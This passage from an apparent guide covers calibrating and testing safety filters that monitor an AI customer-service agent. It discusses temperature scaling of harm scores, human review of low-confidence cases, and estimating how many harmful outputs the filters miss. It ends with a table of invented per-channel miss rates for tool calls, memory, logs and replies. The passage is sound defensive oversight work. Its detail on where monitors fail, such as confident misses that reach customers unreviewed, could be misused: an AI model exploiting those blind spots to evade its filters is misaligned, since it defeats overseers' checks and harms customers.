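Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a constant, and converts it back. With a constant of 6, a harm score of 98% becomes 66%, 80% becomes 56%, and 40% becomes 48%. The order stays the same, and the same two replies remain above a 50% threshold. The scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no decisions.

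If the shop used a threshold of 90%, it would have to lower the threshold to 59% to keep the same decisions. It should also calibrate the scores on its own traffic, because scores calibrated on a test set in which half of the items are harmful will be far too high when only one reply in 1,000 is harmful.

#### Sending uncertain cases to people

Hu then measured each model's error rate on the items it would still decide if people reviewed the half with the lowest confidence scores. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25% because many of its mistakes had high confidence scores. Reviewing a random half would have left both rates about the same.

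Human review therefore helps when a filter is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct decisions and the reviewer can judge the item better than the filter. Reviewing half the drafts would be too much for the shop, since 500 of every 1,000 would take more than four hours at 30 seconds each. The shop could instead measure the benefit of reviewing the 2% of drafts with the lowest filter confidence. Drafts that the filter wrongly passes with high confidence would still reach customers without review.

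### Finding misses after launch

If people review only flagged replies, the shop can calculate the filter's precision but not its recall, because nobody sees the replies it missed. If the number of flags falls, the agent may have improved or the filter may have stopped working.

To estimate recall, the shop has to review a random sample of unflagged outputs too. In this invented month, the filter checks 100,000 outputs and flags 500, of which 300 are really bad. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged outputs and find two bad ones:

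1. The estimated share of bad outputs among the unflagged ones is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to 99,500 outputs, this gives about 199 misses.
3. Estimated recall is 300 ÷ (300 + 199), or 60%.

The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 717 misses, or recall of 29% to 93%. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, there could have been nearly 300 misses and a recall of only 50%. Combining several months of data narrows the range, as long as the agent and the filters haven't changed.

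The shop can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If reviewers read one in four of those outputs, each miss they find there counts as four. They still have to sample the low scores, where the filter's confident misses are. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs and hiding the filter's decision also helps keep reviewers from simply agreeing with it.

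Each channel needs its own sample, since an address in a log won't show up in a review of final answers. The shop should also limit who reads the samples, because unflagged outputs may contain personal data that the filter missed.

### The completed test record

The shop should set an acceptable miss rate for each channel before the test, and it can't copy the measured rates from a published comparison. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, scored 7,232 prompts with the response left empty, so its rates don't measure how well a filter checks responses.

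The miss rates below are invented. Each row assumes 300 different planted faults of the kind its check should catch. A check that misses none of the 300 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

| Channel | Check | When it runs | What it can still prevent | Measured miss rate (invented) | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Tool arguments, `lookup_customer` | Compare the order with the signed-in customer | Before the lookup | Access to another customer's record | 0 of 300 | Reject the call and ask for the order number |
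| Tool arguments, `issue_refund` | Schema, order comparison and spending limits | Before the payment | The refund | 0 of 300 | Reject the call and pass the case to a person |
| Tool arguments, `send_email` | Recipient match, moderation and redaction | Before the email leaves the outbox | The email, and any refund staged with it | 9 of 300 (3%) | Hold everything in the outbox for a person |
| Messages to the fraud-checking agent | List of permitted fields | Before the message leaves | Disclosure to the other agent's operator | 0 of 300 | Remove the extra fields and validate again |
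| Memory | Fixed fields and redaction | Before storage | Disclosure in later runs | 6 of 300 (2%) | Discard the summary |
| Logs | Redaction with a low threshold | Before each entry is written | Disclosure to engineers and monitoring companies | 24 of 300 (8%) | Record only the time, tool, customer number and recipient |
| Displayed reasoning | Software discards the reasoning | Before display or storage | Disclosure on the screen | 0 of 300 | Block the release until the display is off |
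| Final answer | Moderation and redaction of the whole reply | Before display | Harmful text or disclosure on the screen, but not a completed refund or email | 12 of 300 (4%) | Show a fixed message that lists the completed actions |
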